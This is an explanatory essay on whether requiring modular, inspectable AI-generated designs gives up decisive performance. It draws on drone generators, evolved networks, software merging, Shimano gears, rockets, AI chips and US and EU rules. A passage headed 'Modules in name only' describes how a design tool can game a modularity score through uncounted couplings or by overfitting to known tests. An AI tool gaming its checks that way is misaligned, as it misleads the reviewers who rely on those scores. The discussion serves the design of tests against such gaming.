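In *GLUE*, Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2025) designed drones with three separate generators. One produces wings, another produces fuselages, and the third arranges the battery, electronics and payload, which it treats as plain boxes. Aebersold and colleagues trained each generator in advance and then left it unchanged, so that a team could use one from another company without retraining it.

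A full description of the drone's shape takes 324 numbers, most of them points on the outlines of its front and rear wings. With the generators, 22 numbers are enough. Some of them select a wing, a fuselage or an arrangement of boxes, and the others position the parts and divide the lift between the wings. A fourth program, the coordinator, learns to choose these numbers:

1. The coordinator turns four random numbers into the 22 settings.
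2. The generators turn the settings into wings, a fuselage and boxes.
3. A geometry program estimates the drone's mass and measures how far it breaks five rules. The wings have to fit the fuselage's mounting faces, sit in the right place, meet the fuselage at the right angle and lift the whole drone, and the boxes have to fit inside the fuselage.
4. Training adjusts the coordinator to reduce the mass and the violations.

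This took 10.5 minutes on one graphics card. Aebersold and colleagues compared the result with two ordinary optimisers, and with coordinators trained on about 70,000 finished designs. The table gives results for a drone carrying 150 kg. A lower mass score is better, though the score isn't a mass in kilograms.

| Method | Designs that obey all five rules | Best mass score | Average mass score |
|---|---|---|---|
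| Coordinator | 96.5% | 1.63 | 1.90 |
| Coordinator with a reward for variety | 85.9% | 1.80 | 3.33 |
| Coordinator that learned from finished designs (best of four types at obeying the rules) | 78.5% | 1.65 | 2.75 |
| Gradient descent | 97.2% | 1.63 | 2.93 |
| Bayesian optimisation, top 1% of designs | 94.5% | 1.89 | 4.23 |

The coordinator's best design matched the best from gradient descent, and its average score was 35% lower than gradient descent's. Gradient descent sometimes stacked the boxes, which made the fuselage fat, and then got stuck because every small move towards a single row made the design worse. The coordinator was less reliable on another mission, where Aebersold and colleagues rewarded variety. One training run produced no valid designs, although 98.6% of the designs from the best run were valid.

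None of these figures measures the modularity penalty, because both optimisers searched the same 22 numbers as the coordinator. Aebersold and colleagues deliberately avoided optimising all 324. Even a search of all 324 would be limited to drones with a separate fuselage, wings and boxes, so it couldn't blend the wings into the fuselage or use the battery's case to stiffen the frame. The mass formula wouldn't reflect the benefit of such sharing anyway, because it uses only the wings' dimensions and the fuselage's surface area. It also ignores stability.

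Separate generators don't guarantee a modular drone either. To save mass, the coordinator wraps the fuselage tightly around the boxes, so an owner who wanted a larger battery might need a new fuselage. This is the geometric nesting that Ulrich associates with integral products. A designer could prevent it by requiring one fuselage to accept batteries of several sizes. Making the fuselage 10% larger in every dimension would fit boxes with a third more volume (1.1³ = 1.33), but would add 21% to its surface area and therefore, under this formula, to its mass.

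The generators also depended on each other in a way that their inputs and outputs didn't show. Aebersold and colleagues trained two fuselage generators on the same 551 shapes and forced one of them to change its output smoothly as its settings changed. The wings were in the right place in 98.4% of the designs made with the smooth generator, but in only 0.5% of those made with the other. A company that buys a generator therefore needs to know how its output changes with its settings, as well as which shapes it can produce.

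### Standard parts from a catalogue

Another way to limit a tool is to let it use only parts that suppliers already sell and have tested. Raines, Barton and Hicks, in *Generative Design as a Configuration Problem*, propose applying this limit after an optimiser has found the lightest shape that can carry the required loads. A second program then looks for a combination of catalogue parts, and of processes such as cutting, bending and welding, that comes close to that shape at a low cost. Their example is a bracket with a complicated branching form, redesigned as bent 8 mm rods, short pieces of 16 mm rod and flat 3 mm plates, all brazed together.

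They want this because the original shapes are hard to manufacture in quantity. 3D printing can leave microscopic cracks, and its cost per part doesn't fall much with volume. Cutting the bracket from a solid block would turn most of the block into scrap.

The proposal includes no experiments, so it gives no estimate of how much weight the catalogue version would add. To compare many combinations quickly, the program would measure the greatest distance between the surfaces of the two shapes, but even a small distance can mean a large loss of strength. If an 8 mm rod replaces a 10 mm one, the surface moves by only 1 mm, but the peak bending stress nearly doubles (1/0.8³ = 1.95). Raines and colleagues acknowledge this problem and would have engineers simulate or test the most promising designs.

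Their main example of the gap between generated shapes and industrial practice is a cabin partition for the Airbus A320, which separates the seats from the galley. In *The future of ALM 3D Printing*, a presentation for Airbus, Sander (2016) reported that the generated version weighed 50% less. It was a lattice of slender metal pieces under a thin cover, and Airbus had to print it in 122 parts because no printer was big enough. By December 2018 the saving was 45%, and ASME (2018), the American engineering society, quoted an Airbus engineer saying that airlines could now install it. But according to Raines and colleagues, manufacturing cost ended the project.

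They describe the first version that an airline installed as a flat panel with a honeycomb core between layers of carbon fibre. Bucher, which made the panel, says it developed the panel itself over more than two years, so it may have been a rival product rather than a simplified copy. Aircraft Interiors International reports Bucher's claim that this type of construction can save more than 30% of the weight. If the savings claimed for the panel and the printed partition had the same baseline, a panel that saved exactly 30% would weigh 27–40% more than the printed partition.

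That difference isn't a modularity penalty, because the honeycomb panel's layers are permanently bonded, which makes it at least as integral as the lattice. The lattice was split into 122 parts to fit the printer, not to separate functions, so the parts don't make it modular either. The partition is better evidence that even a large weight saving may not cover the cost of an expensive process. The brazed bracket is also a weak example of modularity. Its pieces are standard, but they share one load and none can be unbolted.

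Standardising whole designs raises the same problem. Lee and Kang (2025), in *Modular Mechanism Design Optimization in Large-Scale Systems with Manufacturing Cost Considerations*, started with 1,026 robot arms that software had optimised for different tasks. They sorted the arms by reach, divided them into groups and replaced every arm in a group with the longest-reaching one. They also gave each group motors strong enough for its most demanding arm. With more groups, fewer arms have motors that are much too strong, but the factory makes fewer copies of each design.

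The best number of groups depends on how many copies a factory must make before mass production becomes cheaper than making arms individually. If that threshold is 50 copies, Lee and Kang find that between 6 and 17 groups give a reasonable compromise. If it is 200, the range shrinks to 4 or 5, because 1,026 arms make only about five groups of 200. These results depend on a cost curve that Lee and Kang assumed. They also concern sharing a design between products, which does not require the design to be modular, since a factory could standardise a fully integral arm. A catalogue therefore helps a reviewer only if the standard parts have separate functions and interfaces.

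### A charge for connections

A tool can also find modules on its own if it penalizes each connection in a design. The best-known test is *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, by Clune, Mouret and Lipson, first posted in 2012. They evolved small neural networks to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both sides of an eight-pixel image, with four pixels on each side. A network can do this by processing each side separately and then combining the two results.

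Clune and colleagues ran 100 trials, each with 1,000 networks and lasting 25,000 generations. In 50 of the trials, a network's chance of reproducing depended only on how many of the 256 possible images it classified correctly. In the other 50, the program also favoured networks with shorter total connection length, but applied this criterion in only a quarter of its comparisons. The researchers then compared the best network from each trial.

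| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity score (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials in which the left and right inputs belonged to separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt when either side may contain a pattern (median) | 65 | 3 |

The modularity score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network. For the last row, Clune and colleagues took networks that already answered one question perfectly and gave them a different one.

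A search does better when it also penalizes connections, partly because networks with fewer connections have fewer settings to get right. A mutation in a modular network also usually affects only one side of the task, so it is less likely to spoil what already works. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at almost every combination, including those with low modularity, but many of the searches without the penalty had stayed in a region of high connection cost that contained few of the best solutions.

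Two controls support this explanation. Replacing the connection cost with a random number didn't help, so the benefit didn't come just from having two goals. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one didn't produce modular networks either. Another research group read an early version of the paper and found that a connection cost also produced modularity when they optimised the architecture of computer chips.

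Clune and colleagues accept that the best possible integral design usually beats the best possible modular one, but say that their result concerns what a search actually finds. A search without the penalty on connections might have caught up if given much more computation. The original task also divided neatly in two, but the penalty still made networks more modular on a task that needed information from all eight pixels at once, so a modular result doesn't prove that the problem was suited to modules.

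Penalizing each connection between modules could greatly reduce the performance of a product with many useful interactions. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per connection, and a design has 40 possible connections between modules that would each add 0.5 points of performance. The tool will reject all 40, and the design will lose 20 points of performance. With a penalty of 0.4 points, the tool would have kept them all. Users therefore need to try several penalties and compare how much performance is lost with each, instead of choosing one in advance.

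### Modules merged after the design is written

The first three methods try to produce a modular product. Parnas suggested an alternative for software, in which people write the design in modules and a tool merges them to recover some of the lost performance.

Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues tried this at Google with data-centre software (*Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications*, 2023). Programmers often split such software into microservices, separate programs that send each other messages over a network. Each message takes time to encode, send and decode. In their proposal, programmers still write separate components that interact only through defined functions, but a tool automatically groups the components into programs. A message between two components in the same program becomes an ordinary function call.

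The test used a web application with eleven microservices. Ghemawat and colleagues first rewrote them all in one programming language so that differences between languages wouldn't affect the result. They then sent each version 10,000 requests a second.

| Version | Processor cores used | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven ordinary microservices | 78 | 5.47 ms |
| Eleven components, kept separate | 28 | 2.66 ms |
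| Eleven components, merged into one program | 9 | 0.38 ms |

The overall improvement, about a ninth as many cores and 14 times faster responses, combines two changes. The first step in the table comes mostly from a more compact message format, which works because all the components are always the same version. Only the second step comes from merging the components. Compared with merging them, keeping them separate required 3.1 times as many cores and made the median response seven times slower.

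The same components ran both separately and merged, so this is close to the fair test that operating-system kernels lack. As with a microkernel, the penalty is largest when each request involves little work, as it did here. The merged version used 0.9 milliseconds of processor time per request and the separate version used 2.8, so about two-thirds of the latter's processor time went on communication.

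In the merged program, a crash in one component can stop all eleven, and operators can't give a busy component more computers without copying the others too. They also replace the whole application at once, so they can't swap one component in the running system. Ghemawat and colleagues consider replacing everything at once an advantage, and cite a study of more than 100 serious failures in which two-thirds came from interactions between different versions. The tool could merge only the components that communicate most and keep the others separate, but the experiment tested only full merging and full separation.

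Few people adopted the method. Service Weaver, the open-source project that grew out of this work, announced that it would stop active development in December 2024 because users had to rewrite large parts of their applications. That obstacle may matter less now that AI agents can rewrite a program as large as Bun in days.

The same idea works on a smaller scale in the kernels that do the heavy calculations for AI systems. Suppose one step multiplies a gigabyte of numbers by a constant and the next adds a constant. If the steps run separately, each reads a gigabyte from memory and writes a gigabyte back, so 4 gigabytes move. A merged kernel does both operations on each number before writing it back, so only 2 gigabytes move. This halves the time when memory speed is the limit. Meta's kernel-writing system gained speed in a similar way.

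### Trusting the merged version

A reviewer who reads the modular description instead of the merged version that runs has to trust that merging didn't change what the design does. That is a bigger assumption if an AI rewrote the code than if a well-tested compiler did.

Equivalence checking can replace much of this trust. A checker looks for any input that makes the modular and merged versions produce different outputs. Suppose the modular version averages two whole numbers by adding them and then halving the sum, while the merged version halves each number first, and both discard fractions. For 3 and 5, the modular version gives 4 and the merged version gives 1 + 2 = 3. A computer can try all 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit numbers, but there are far too many pairs of 64-bit numbers to try, so the checker treats the inputs as unknowns and tries to prove that no pair gives different answers.

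The reviewer then has to trust the checker, but one checker can check thousands of designs, and experts can examine it more thoroughly than they could each merged program. If a proof is impractical, the two versions can at least be run on the same large set of tests, as the old and new versions of Bun were.

An equivalence check that compares outputs would miss that a fault can spread between components once they are merged, because the eleven components give the same answers together or apart until one of them crashes. Merging can also change the order of additions, which slightly changes how computers round decimals, so the check has to allow small discrepancies and somebody has to decide how small. If the modular description contains a mistake, even a perfect check only confirms that the merged version contains it too.

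Engineers can sometimes prove that two software designs are equivalent, but they can't do this for physical products. If a tool merged a bracket with the casing it supports, the new part would have to match the old pair in strength, stiffness, vibration and heat flow under every load and temperature that might occur in use. Engineers can simulate and test only a sample of these conditions.

### Modules in name only

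Rewarding modularity requires a way to measure it, and a search will exploit whatever the measure leaves out. Measures such as the SMI use a table of known connections, so a coupling missing from the table can't lower the score. For example, if the score penalizes wires but not heat transfer, a design whose parts interact through heat scores better than one that connects them with wires.

Thompson's evolved circuit shows how a penalty on connections could miss links between parts. The circuit relied on cells with no connected path to the output, so the penalty would have counted no link between those cells and the output. It might even have encouraged the search to use more of these uncounted links.

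Ordinary engineering designs offer many similar opportunities:

- **Heat:** The drone's battery and electronics can obey all five of the rules in *GLUE* while the battery overheats the electronics. The generator that arranges them favours compact layouts, and none of the rules mentions temperature.
- **Timing:** A controller reads a sensor 12 milliseconds after asking for a measurement, without checking that the new value has arrived. This works while the sensor takes 10 milliseconds. A replacement that takes 15 would meet an interface that promises only "a measurement", but the controller would use the old value.
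- **Shared memory:** Two software modules never call each other, but one leaves a number in memory that the other reads. A table of function calls has an empty cell where this dependency should be.

A tool can also get a good modularity score by moving the module boundaries. It might group two tightly coupled parts into a single module, or route every interaction through a central part that is not penalized because it counts as a bus.

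Testers can find hidden couplings by disturbing one module in every way its interface allows and watching for changes in the others. Swapping in another designer's part is one such disturbance, but those designed for the test can be more extreme.

| Hidden coupling | Disturbance | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Replace a module with a heater that gives off as much heat as the interface allows | A neighbour slows down or fails |
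| Timing | Deliver a module's signals at random times within the allowed range | Another module uses old or incomplete data |
| Shared memory | Give each module its own memory, or overwrite the shared memory between calls | A module crashes or its answers change |
| Shared power supply | Vary the current that a module draws, up to its limit | Another module's output shifts |

The results can fill in a second design structure matrix from measured effects instead of the designer's list. Any mark that appears only in the measured matrix is a hidden coupling, so the modularity score should use that matrix. With ten modules and five kinds of disturbance, 50 tests apply each disturbance to each module once. Some couplings appear only when two modules act together, for instance when two pumps overheat a case that neither would overheat alone. Testing every pair of modules with every combination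 of disturbances, one for each module, takes 45 × 25 = 1,125 tests, which is easy in simulation but slow on real hardware.

If the tool has access to all the tests while it designs, it may produce a design with a coupling between modules that the tests don't detect. Similarly, the search for gravitational-wave detectors favoured designs that were sensitive mainly at the frequencies it tested. The testers should therefore withhold some disturbances from the tool until the design is finished. Even if the design passes those tests, they show only that its modules are independent within the range tested.

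### An experiment to measure the penalty

An AI design tool makes a proper measurement of the modularity penalty much more practical, because the same designer can work on both versions with the same effort. The experiment could work like this:

1. Fix the product's functions, materials, manufacturing methods and measure of performance.
2. Let the tool design the product with complete freedom to merge parts.
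3. Give it the same amount of computing to design the product with required modules.
4. Repeat both many times, with several different computing budgets.
5. Use disturbance tests to check that the required modules are really independent.
6. Build the best design of each kind and measure its performance.

The different budgets matter because a free search can do worse than a modular one simply by getting stuck, as it did for Clune and colleagues. Every modular design is also available to the free search, so the best free design can't be worse than the best modular one. If the results seem to show otherwise, the free search hasn't found the best design. Researchers can start some free searches from the best modular design and let the tool merge its parts. Any improvement is then a minimum estimate of the performance penalty of modularity.

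For the drone, the free search would need a description that includes blended wings and load-bearing batteries, and a simulator that can calculate their mass, heat and stability. Building this simulator would probably be the hardest part. If the final mass varies by about 5% from run to run, detecting an average difference of 2% would take roughly 100 runs of each kind. At the coordinator's 10.5 minutes per run, each set would take less than a day on one graphics card, although a more realistic simulator would be much slower.

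The penalty also depends on where the boundaries between modules go, so the researchers should test several ways of dividing the drone. One version might make only the battery replaceable, while another separates every function. In a third, the tool could design the drone in modules and then merge them, keeping each module's function and shape. The mass saved by merging would come from removing joints and casings, and any remaining gap between the merged version and the best design made without the modularity requirement would come from designing the drone in modules.

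## When would requiring modular AI-generated designs give up decisive performance?

Researchers who had measured a modularity penalty would still have to work out whether it mattered. A 5% loss in performance could make one project fail and go unnoticed in another. A loss is decisive if it makes a task impossible, causes defeat in a contest, or is multiplied by the rest of the system into a much larger loss.

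### Decisive losses

The size of a modularity penalty means little unless we also know how far the integral design exceeds the requirement. Suppose an aircraft has to cross 2,000 km of sea, and a modular design has 3% less range than an integral one. If the integral design can fly 2,050 km, the modular one falls about 12 km short. If the integral design can fly 2,500 km, the modular one arrives with 425 km to spare.

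In a contest, the importance of the performance penalty depends on its size relative to the other differences between the rivals. Suppose a modular racing car is 2% slower on average than an integral one. If each car's speed varies from race to race with a standard deviation of 5%, the modular car still wins 39% of the time. If the standard deviation is only 0.5%, it wins about one race in 400. A small penalty matters less in most markets than in races, because people will buy a slower product if it is cheaper. It matters more in some military contests, because the side that detects the other first may be the only one to fire.

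In a rocket, a small increase in structural weight can cause a proportionally larger loss of payload. Suppose the last stage reaches orbit with a total mass of 10 tonnes, 4 for the empty stage and 6 for the payload. With the same engines and propellant, the rocket can still bring only 10 tonnes to orbit, so each extra kilogram of stage displaces a kilogram of payload. If separate casings and joints make the stage 10% heavier, it weighs 4.4 tonnes and the payload shrinks to 5.6 tonnes, a loss of 6.7%. The percentage loss is much larger when the payload is a small share of the total.

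| Empty stage | Payload | Payload lost if the stage is 10% heavier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tonnes | 6 tonnes | 6.7% |
| 6 tonnes | 4 tonnes | 15% |
| 8 tonnes | 2 tonnes | 40% |

In the first case, the designers could recover the lost payload by making the whole rocket 7% larger (6/5.6 = 1.07), so the penalty would only be extra money. It would be decisive only if something, such as the thrust of the available engines, ruled out a larger rocket. In other systems, a loss in one module causes a proportionally smaller loss in the whole, as when a slower module accounts for only a small part of a program's running time.

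### Christensen's theory

The best-known theory of when customers choose integral products over modular ones for their performance comes from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, and the Open Group's *Product Architecture* summarises it. Standard interfaces leave engineers less freedom, so a modular product performs worse. Customers will pay extra for an integral product while every product on the market falls short of what they need. Once products do more than customers need, customers stop paying for further improvement and choose a cheaper modular product that is good enough.

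The theory grew out of the history of computers. Early personal computers were much weaker than minicomputers, the cabinet-sized machines that many companies used. They sold mainly to people whom minicomputers didn't serve. Personal computers improved until a network of them could do a minicomputer's work. Customers then stopped paying a premium for minicomputers, and the personal computer maker Compaq bought DEC, which made minicomputers.

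Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman (2002), in *Disruption, disintegration and the dissipation of differentiability*, apply the same reasoning to companies. They conclude that making more of a product in-house is most advantageous where customers are under-served, and tends to be a disadvantage where they are over-served. This concerns who makes the parts, which is separate from how the parts fit together, since one company can make every part of a modular product.

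How long an integral product keeps its advantage depends on how fast customers' needs grow. Suppose customers need a performance of 100, the integral product delivers 80, and the modular one delivers 20% less, or 64. Both products improve by 20% a year.

| Yearly growth of the need | Integral product meets it after | Modular product meets it after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 15% | 5.2 years | 10.5 years |
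| 18% | 13 years | 27 years |
| 20% | Never | Never |

A rule requiring modular designs would delay an adequate product by less than two years if people's needs grew slowly, but by more than a decade if needs grew nearly as fast as performance. AI design tools could shorten these delays by speeding up improvement, but not if people's needs grew faster as well.

### Shimano's gears

Bicycle gears are a good test of the theory because they became less modular in a mature industry. In *The Power of Integrality*, Fixson and Park (2007) followed six components from 1980 to 1990: the shifter, the derailleur that moves the chain, the freewheel that carries the rear sprockets, the chain, the hub and the brake lever. In the early 1980s, more than 50 firms made at least one of these, and a derailleur from one firm worked with a chain from any other. The Japanese firm Shimano made all six, but supplied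 each one for only 12% to 20% of road bicycles.

At that time, riders had to feel for the right lever position when they changed gear. In 1985 Shimano introduced index shifting, in which each click of the shifter moves the chain exactly one sprocket. To make the clicks line up with the sprockets, Shimano redesigned the shifter, derailleur, freewheel and chain together, and they no longer worked with other firms' parts. Its main rivals released their own index systems in 1986 and 1987, also with incompatible parts. In 1989 Shimano tied the hub to the freewheel too, in a design that let riders change gear while pedalling hard.

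| Share of models with all six components from one firm | Road bicycles | Mountain bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 13% | 7% |
| 1988 | 39% | 47% |
| 1990 | Over 90% | Over 90% |

By 1990 Shimano supplied 57% of road models and nearly 80% of mountain models. Fixson and Park counted bicycle models because they had no sales figures, but their counting method is unlikely to explain a change this large. They also checked whether advertising or price could explain the change, but the three largest firms bought similar amounts of advertising in the main cycling magazine and all sold sets at a wide range of prices.

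Shimano had tried something similar a few years earlier and failed. It launched incompatible components with better aerodynamics, but most customers saw no value in them, and dealers resented having to buy special tools. Shimano then went back to interchangeable parts. When it introduced index shifting, it gave dealers the tools and trained them. Mountain biking was also becoming popular, and riders on rough ground particularly wanted to change gear without taking a hand off the handlebar.

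The two launches fit Christensen's theory fairly well. Both sets were integral, and only the one that improved something customers cared about succeeded. But the theory would have been hard to use in advance. In 1984 someone could reasonably have said that bicycle gears were good enough, since people had been riding with them for decades. Fixson and Park also point out that Christensen and colleagues start from customers needing more, whereas Shimano acted on its own initiative.

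Shimano's market share probably overstates how much the better shifting mattered, because the integral design also excluded some competitors and was hard for others to copy. Incompatible parts hurt specialists such as chain makers, whose chains no longer fit the derailleurs and freewheels they used to fit. Larger rivals could build complete sets, but they struggled to identify the source of Shimano's advantage and took several years to catch up. Fixson and Park acknowledge that one industry is a weak basis for generalising. For a government deciding whether to allow integral designs, the case is evidence both for and against them, since riders got better gears but a much less competitive market.

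### Criticism of the theory

Christensen's account of good-enough products belongs to a broader theory of "disruption", in which simpler and cheaper products displace market leaders. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested that theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They asked experts on each of the 77 examples in Christensen's first two books on the subject whether the leading firms had been improving their products, had exceeded customers' needs, could have responded to the newcomer, and had lost out.

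Only seven of the 77 cases met all four conditions. In 60 cases, the experts thought that the leading firms had not exceeded customers' needs and were unlikely to. One reason was that needs grew along with performance. When local computer networks became faster, for example, customers found uses for the extra speed. Christensen had chosen these cases as illustrations, so they should have fit his theory unusually well. In *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, King (2017) adds that several statistical studies by other researchers also failed to confirm the theory.

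These results are a strong reason not to assume that a product will soon be good enough. They are weaker evidence about architecture, because many of the 77 cases, such as department stores and community colleges, have little to do with product modularity, and the survey included no questions about it.

In Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong*, the analyst Ben Thompson argues more specifically that Christensen's predictions about Apple failed because consumers value ease of use, which a product can't have too much of and which doesn't appear on a list of specifications. Christensen predicted in 2006 that Apple couldn't sustain the iPod's success, and in 2007 that the iPhone was unlikely to succeed. In 2012 he still worried that modular rivals would overtake Apple. Thompson accepts that the theory works better for business buyers, who compare features and prices and often buy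 for other people. If he is right, the theory is more reliable for office software than for phones.

Other researchers question whether products drift towards modularity at all. *Modularity-as-Property, Modularization-as-Process, and 'Modularity'-as-Frame* (MacDuffie, 2013) suggests that the modular personal computer may be an exception. It compares two carmakers' attempts to use modules. Ford modeled itself on the computer industry and focused on making its designs modular, which kept it from learning how the modules affected each other. Hyundai worked more closely with its suppliers and improved its designs over the long term. *Persistence of Integration in the Face of Specialization* (Kapoor, 2013) finds that integrated firms in the semiconductor industry survived alongside the specialists expected to replace them.

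The useful part of Christensen's theory is the question of whether more performance would still change what people can do or will pay for. Designers have to answer it for each product, and again as needs change.

### Six questions about a product

Heydari, Mosleh and Dalili (2016), in *From Modular to Distributed Open Architectures*, argue that the most integral design gives the highest value when a system has one user, one mission and no uncertainty. Modules become more valuable as needs vary between users or over time, but they can harm performance when margins are thin. Mosleh, Dalili and Heydari (2016), in *Distributed or Monolithic?*, calculate this trade-off for satellites, comparing one large satellite with several small ones that share the work by radio. They consider only designs that are already technically viable, so it makes sense to ask whether a modular product could do the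 job before adding up the benefits of flexibility.

These findings and the evidence on penalties suggest asking the following, in this order:

1. Is the performance that people value global? If it depends on one part, such as the brightness of a lamp, designers can improve that part inside its own module, and a modularity rule costs little.
2. How strongly do the parts affect each other? If the coupling is weak, or designers can predict it and set targets that allow for it, separate modules can come close to the best design.
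3. Does the rest of the system multiply a small loss? If it doesn't, most penalties of a few per cent are tolerable, except in a close contest.
4. Does the product already do all that people need? If it does, and the need is growing slowly, even a large penalty may not matter.
5. Can the modules be large? Designers can often put the most strongly coupled parts in one module and keep standard interfaces around it.
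6. Can a tool merge the modules when it builds the product? If so, people can review a modular description and still use an integral product, provided that someone can check that the two are equivalent.

A modularity rule is most likely to give up decisive performance when the answers to the first three questions indicate a large loss and the answers to the last three show no way to avoid it. The second question is usually the hardest to answer. According to the Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory*, an interface is modular only if the people on both sides know which attributes matter, can measure them, and face no unpredictable interactions. The last condition is the most likely to fail in a new product.

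Here are rough answers for five kinds of product.

| | Rocket stage | Radio front end | AI accelerator | Factory equipment | Business software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global performance? | Yes, mass | Partly, efficiency and noise | Yes, speed and power use | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Strong coupling? | Yes | Yes | Yes, between processor and memory | Varies | Weak |
| Loss multiplied? | Yes | At the limit of its range | Yes, across many chips | Rarely | Rarely |
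| Need already met? | Depends on the payload | Often | No | Often | Usually |
| Large modules possible? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merging when built? | Hard to check | Hard to check | In its software | Hard to check | Yes |

### Rockets, radios and AI chips

Rocket stages are the clearest case for an exception. The mass of every part matters, and merging parts can reduce the total. Some stages, for instance, have a single wall between the fuel and oxidiser tanks. This removes a wall and shortens the stage, but each tank's temperature and pressure then affect the other. A rule requiring separate tanks would reduce payload to provide an interface that nobody is likely to use, since mechanics don't replace individual tanks on the launch pad.

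A rule about larger modules would do much less harm, because engineers already test engines separately and attach satellites through standard fittings. Losing a tonne of payload capacity also isn't always decisive. If the satellite weighs 5.5 tonnes, the heavier stage in the first example can still launch it with 100 kg to spare. However, the 10% penalty in that example is hypothetical, and the aircraft comparisons don't show what the penalty would be for a rocket.

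A radio front end is the set of circuits between the antenna and the rest of a radio. Suppose a standard interface in the front end, between the transmitter's amplifier and the antenna, wastes 1 decibel, or about 21% of the power. In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of distance, so the range shrinks by about 11%. A radar's signal travels out and back, so its strength falls with the fourth power of distance and the range shrinks by about 6%. Someone using a phone near a mast would never notice this loss, but it could break the link to a distant spacecraft or let an opponent detect the radar's operator first.

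The modules can be as large as the pixel combiners, which engineers can swap at their ports. There is little evidence of a large performance penalty, because nobody has compared a fully merged front end with a modular one built to the same standard.

AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculation for AI systems, are the hardest case. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 of them, and a modularity rule makes each chip 10% slower. The company needs about 11,000 more chips to keep the same schedule, even if the work divides perfectly among them. If it can't get them, a 90-day training run takes 100 days. Whether that delay matters depends on how close the company's rivals are. A data centre with a fixed power supply may not be able to add chips. If modular chips use 10% more energy for each calculation, such a site does about 9% less work for as long as it runs.

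The need for computing power also shows no sign of being met, because developers have used faster chips to train larger models. The point at which Christensen would call performance good enough may therefore be a long way off. But a rule could allow the processor and its memory to share one package, and require standard connections between packages and between servers. AI agents can also merge steps in the software that runs on the chips, with tests to check the answers. How much speed modular hardware would lose is uncertain, because neither AMD nor Framework gave a figure.

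### Factories and offices

Most factory equipment stands on a floor, so its weight matters little, and time lost to repairs can matter more than top speed. Suppose an integral machine is out of use 12% of the time, and a modular one runs 5% slower but is out of use only 4% of the time, because mechanics can swap a broken module. The integral machine produces 88% of what it would if it never stopped. The modular one produces more, 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 91% of that same amount. If another machine in the production line is slower than both, the modular machine's lower speed doesn't reduce the line's output.

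Fixson and Park mention a study of the electronic controllers that Fanuc made for machine tools between 1962 and 1997. The controllers became more integral for a few years after microprocessors arrived, then resumed becoming more modular. This suggests that even where modules suit a product, a rule requiring them should allow exceptions for new technologies whose interactions people don't yet understand. Some equipment also has requirements closer to a rocket's than to an ordinary machine tool's. A fast robot arm has to carry its own motors, and a machine that prints computer chips needs extreme precision. There is little direct evidence on modularity's performance penalties or on repair times for factory equipment as a whole.

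Business software is the best candidate for a rule requiring modular designs. The experts in King and Baatartogtokh's study thought that the customer-management software company Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks fitted all four parts of Christensen's theory, including that the older products did more than many customers needed.

Companies can also avoid much of the penalty by merging modules when they build the program, as Google did in its test with eleven components. Even without merging, a person waiting for an invoice to appear wouldn't notice the extra milliseconds, although the company would have to pay for more processor cores. The main exceptions are contests such as automated share trading, where the fastest program gets the deal. Salesforce and QuickBooks are only two products, and the study didn't measure how modular they were.

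### The American rule for weapons

Some governments already require modular designs in certain fields, and have had to decide what to do when modularity is impractical. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirement for modular open system approach in major defense acquisition programs; definitions*, the US military must use a "modular open system approach" to design major weapons that pass certain approval stages after January 2019. The stated aims are to allow gradual upgrades and to increase competition, innovation and interoperability, and don't include making designs easier to inspect for hazards.

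The duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable". Another part of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the official responsible for approving a major programme to make a written statement before it can enter full development. If the programme uses the approach, the official must confirm that it has clearly defined interfaces between the platform and its main components, that these interfaces follow widely supported standards where suitable ones exist, and that the government has arranged to obtain the necessary intellectual property rights. Otherwise, the official must state that the approach "is not practicable".

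Two features of this law would suit a rule for AI-generated designs. It concerns interfaces between major components, so a contractor can make the inside of a radar as integral as it likes. The programme must also identify which performance requirements are likely to change as technology and threats develop, and set the minimum acceptable level for each at the start. These steps identify the parts that people will probably want to replace and establish in advance how much performance they need.

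The exception is much vaguer, because the provision doesn't specify how large a loss of performance would make modularity impracticable, or require anyone to compare a modular design with an integral one. In January 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 20 programmes and found that none had formally analysed the costs and benefits of using a modular approach, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says DOD Must Improve Modular Open Systems Use in Weapons Development*. Without such an analysis, nobody can tell whether a programme that rejected modules avoided a serious performance penalty or just extra work, or whether one that adopted them gave up too much.

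Hill (2025), in *Pentagon are losing out on modular open systems approach*, reports that the auditors also found the military may miss long-term savings because programmes don't coordinate. A standard interface on one aircraft is of limited use if the next aircraft has a different one. GAO found in a 2023 report that most programmes said they were using the approach, but did not consistently plan to verify this before important stages such as the start of production. A similar rule for AI tools would have the same weakness if nobody tested whether the modules were independent.

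### The European rule for phone batteries

The European Union's ecodesign regulation for smartphones and tablets, which has applied since June 2025, has a much more precise exception. Ordinary users must generally be able to replace a phone's battery with basic tools or none. A manufacturer can limit battery replacement to repairers if the battery keeps at least 83% of its capacity after 500 full charges and 80% after 1,000. The phone must also keep out dust and survive half an hour under a metre of water.

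This exception lets manufacturers make phones last either by making the battery easy to replace or by making it last longer and sealing the phone. Sealing is one reason to integrate a battery more closely. Laboratories can test both conditions, so a manufacturer can't claim the exception just by saying that a removable battery would be inconvenient. The exception doesn't guarantee that the battery will last as long as the rest of the phone, since someone who uses a full charge every day reaches 1,000 charges in less than three years.

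A similar rule for AI-generated designs could require developers who want to merge two modules to show, by comparing designs developed with equal effort, that keeping the modules separate would reduce performance by more than a stated amount. They would also have to provide other evidence of safety, such as tests of the whole product over a wider range of conditions. This second requirement is harder to write for safety than for batteries, because a battery's capacity is one number, while a new machine may have hazards that nobody has thought to test for.

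### Proposals for inspectable AI designs

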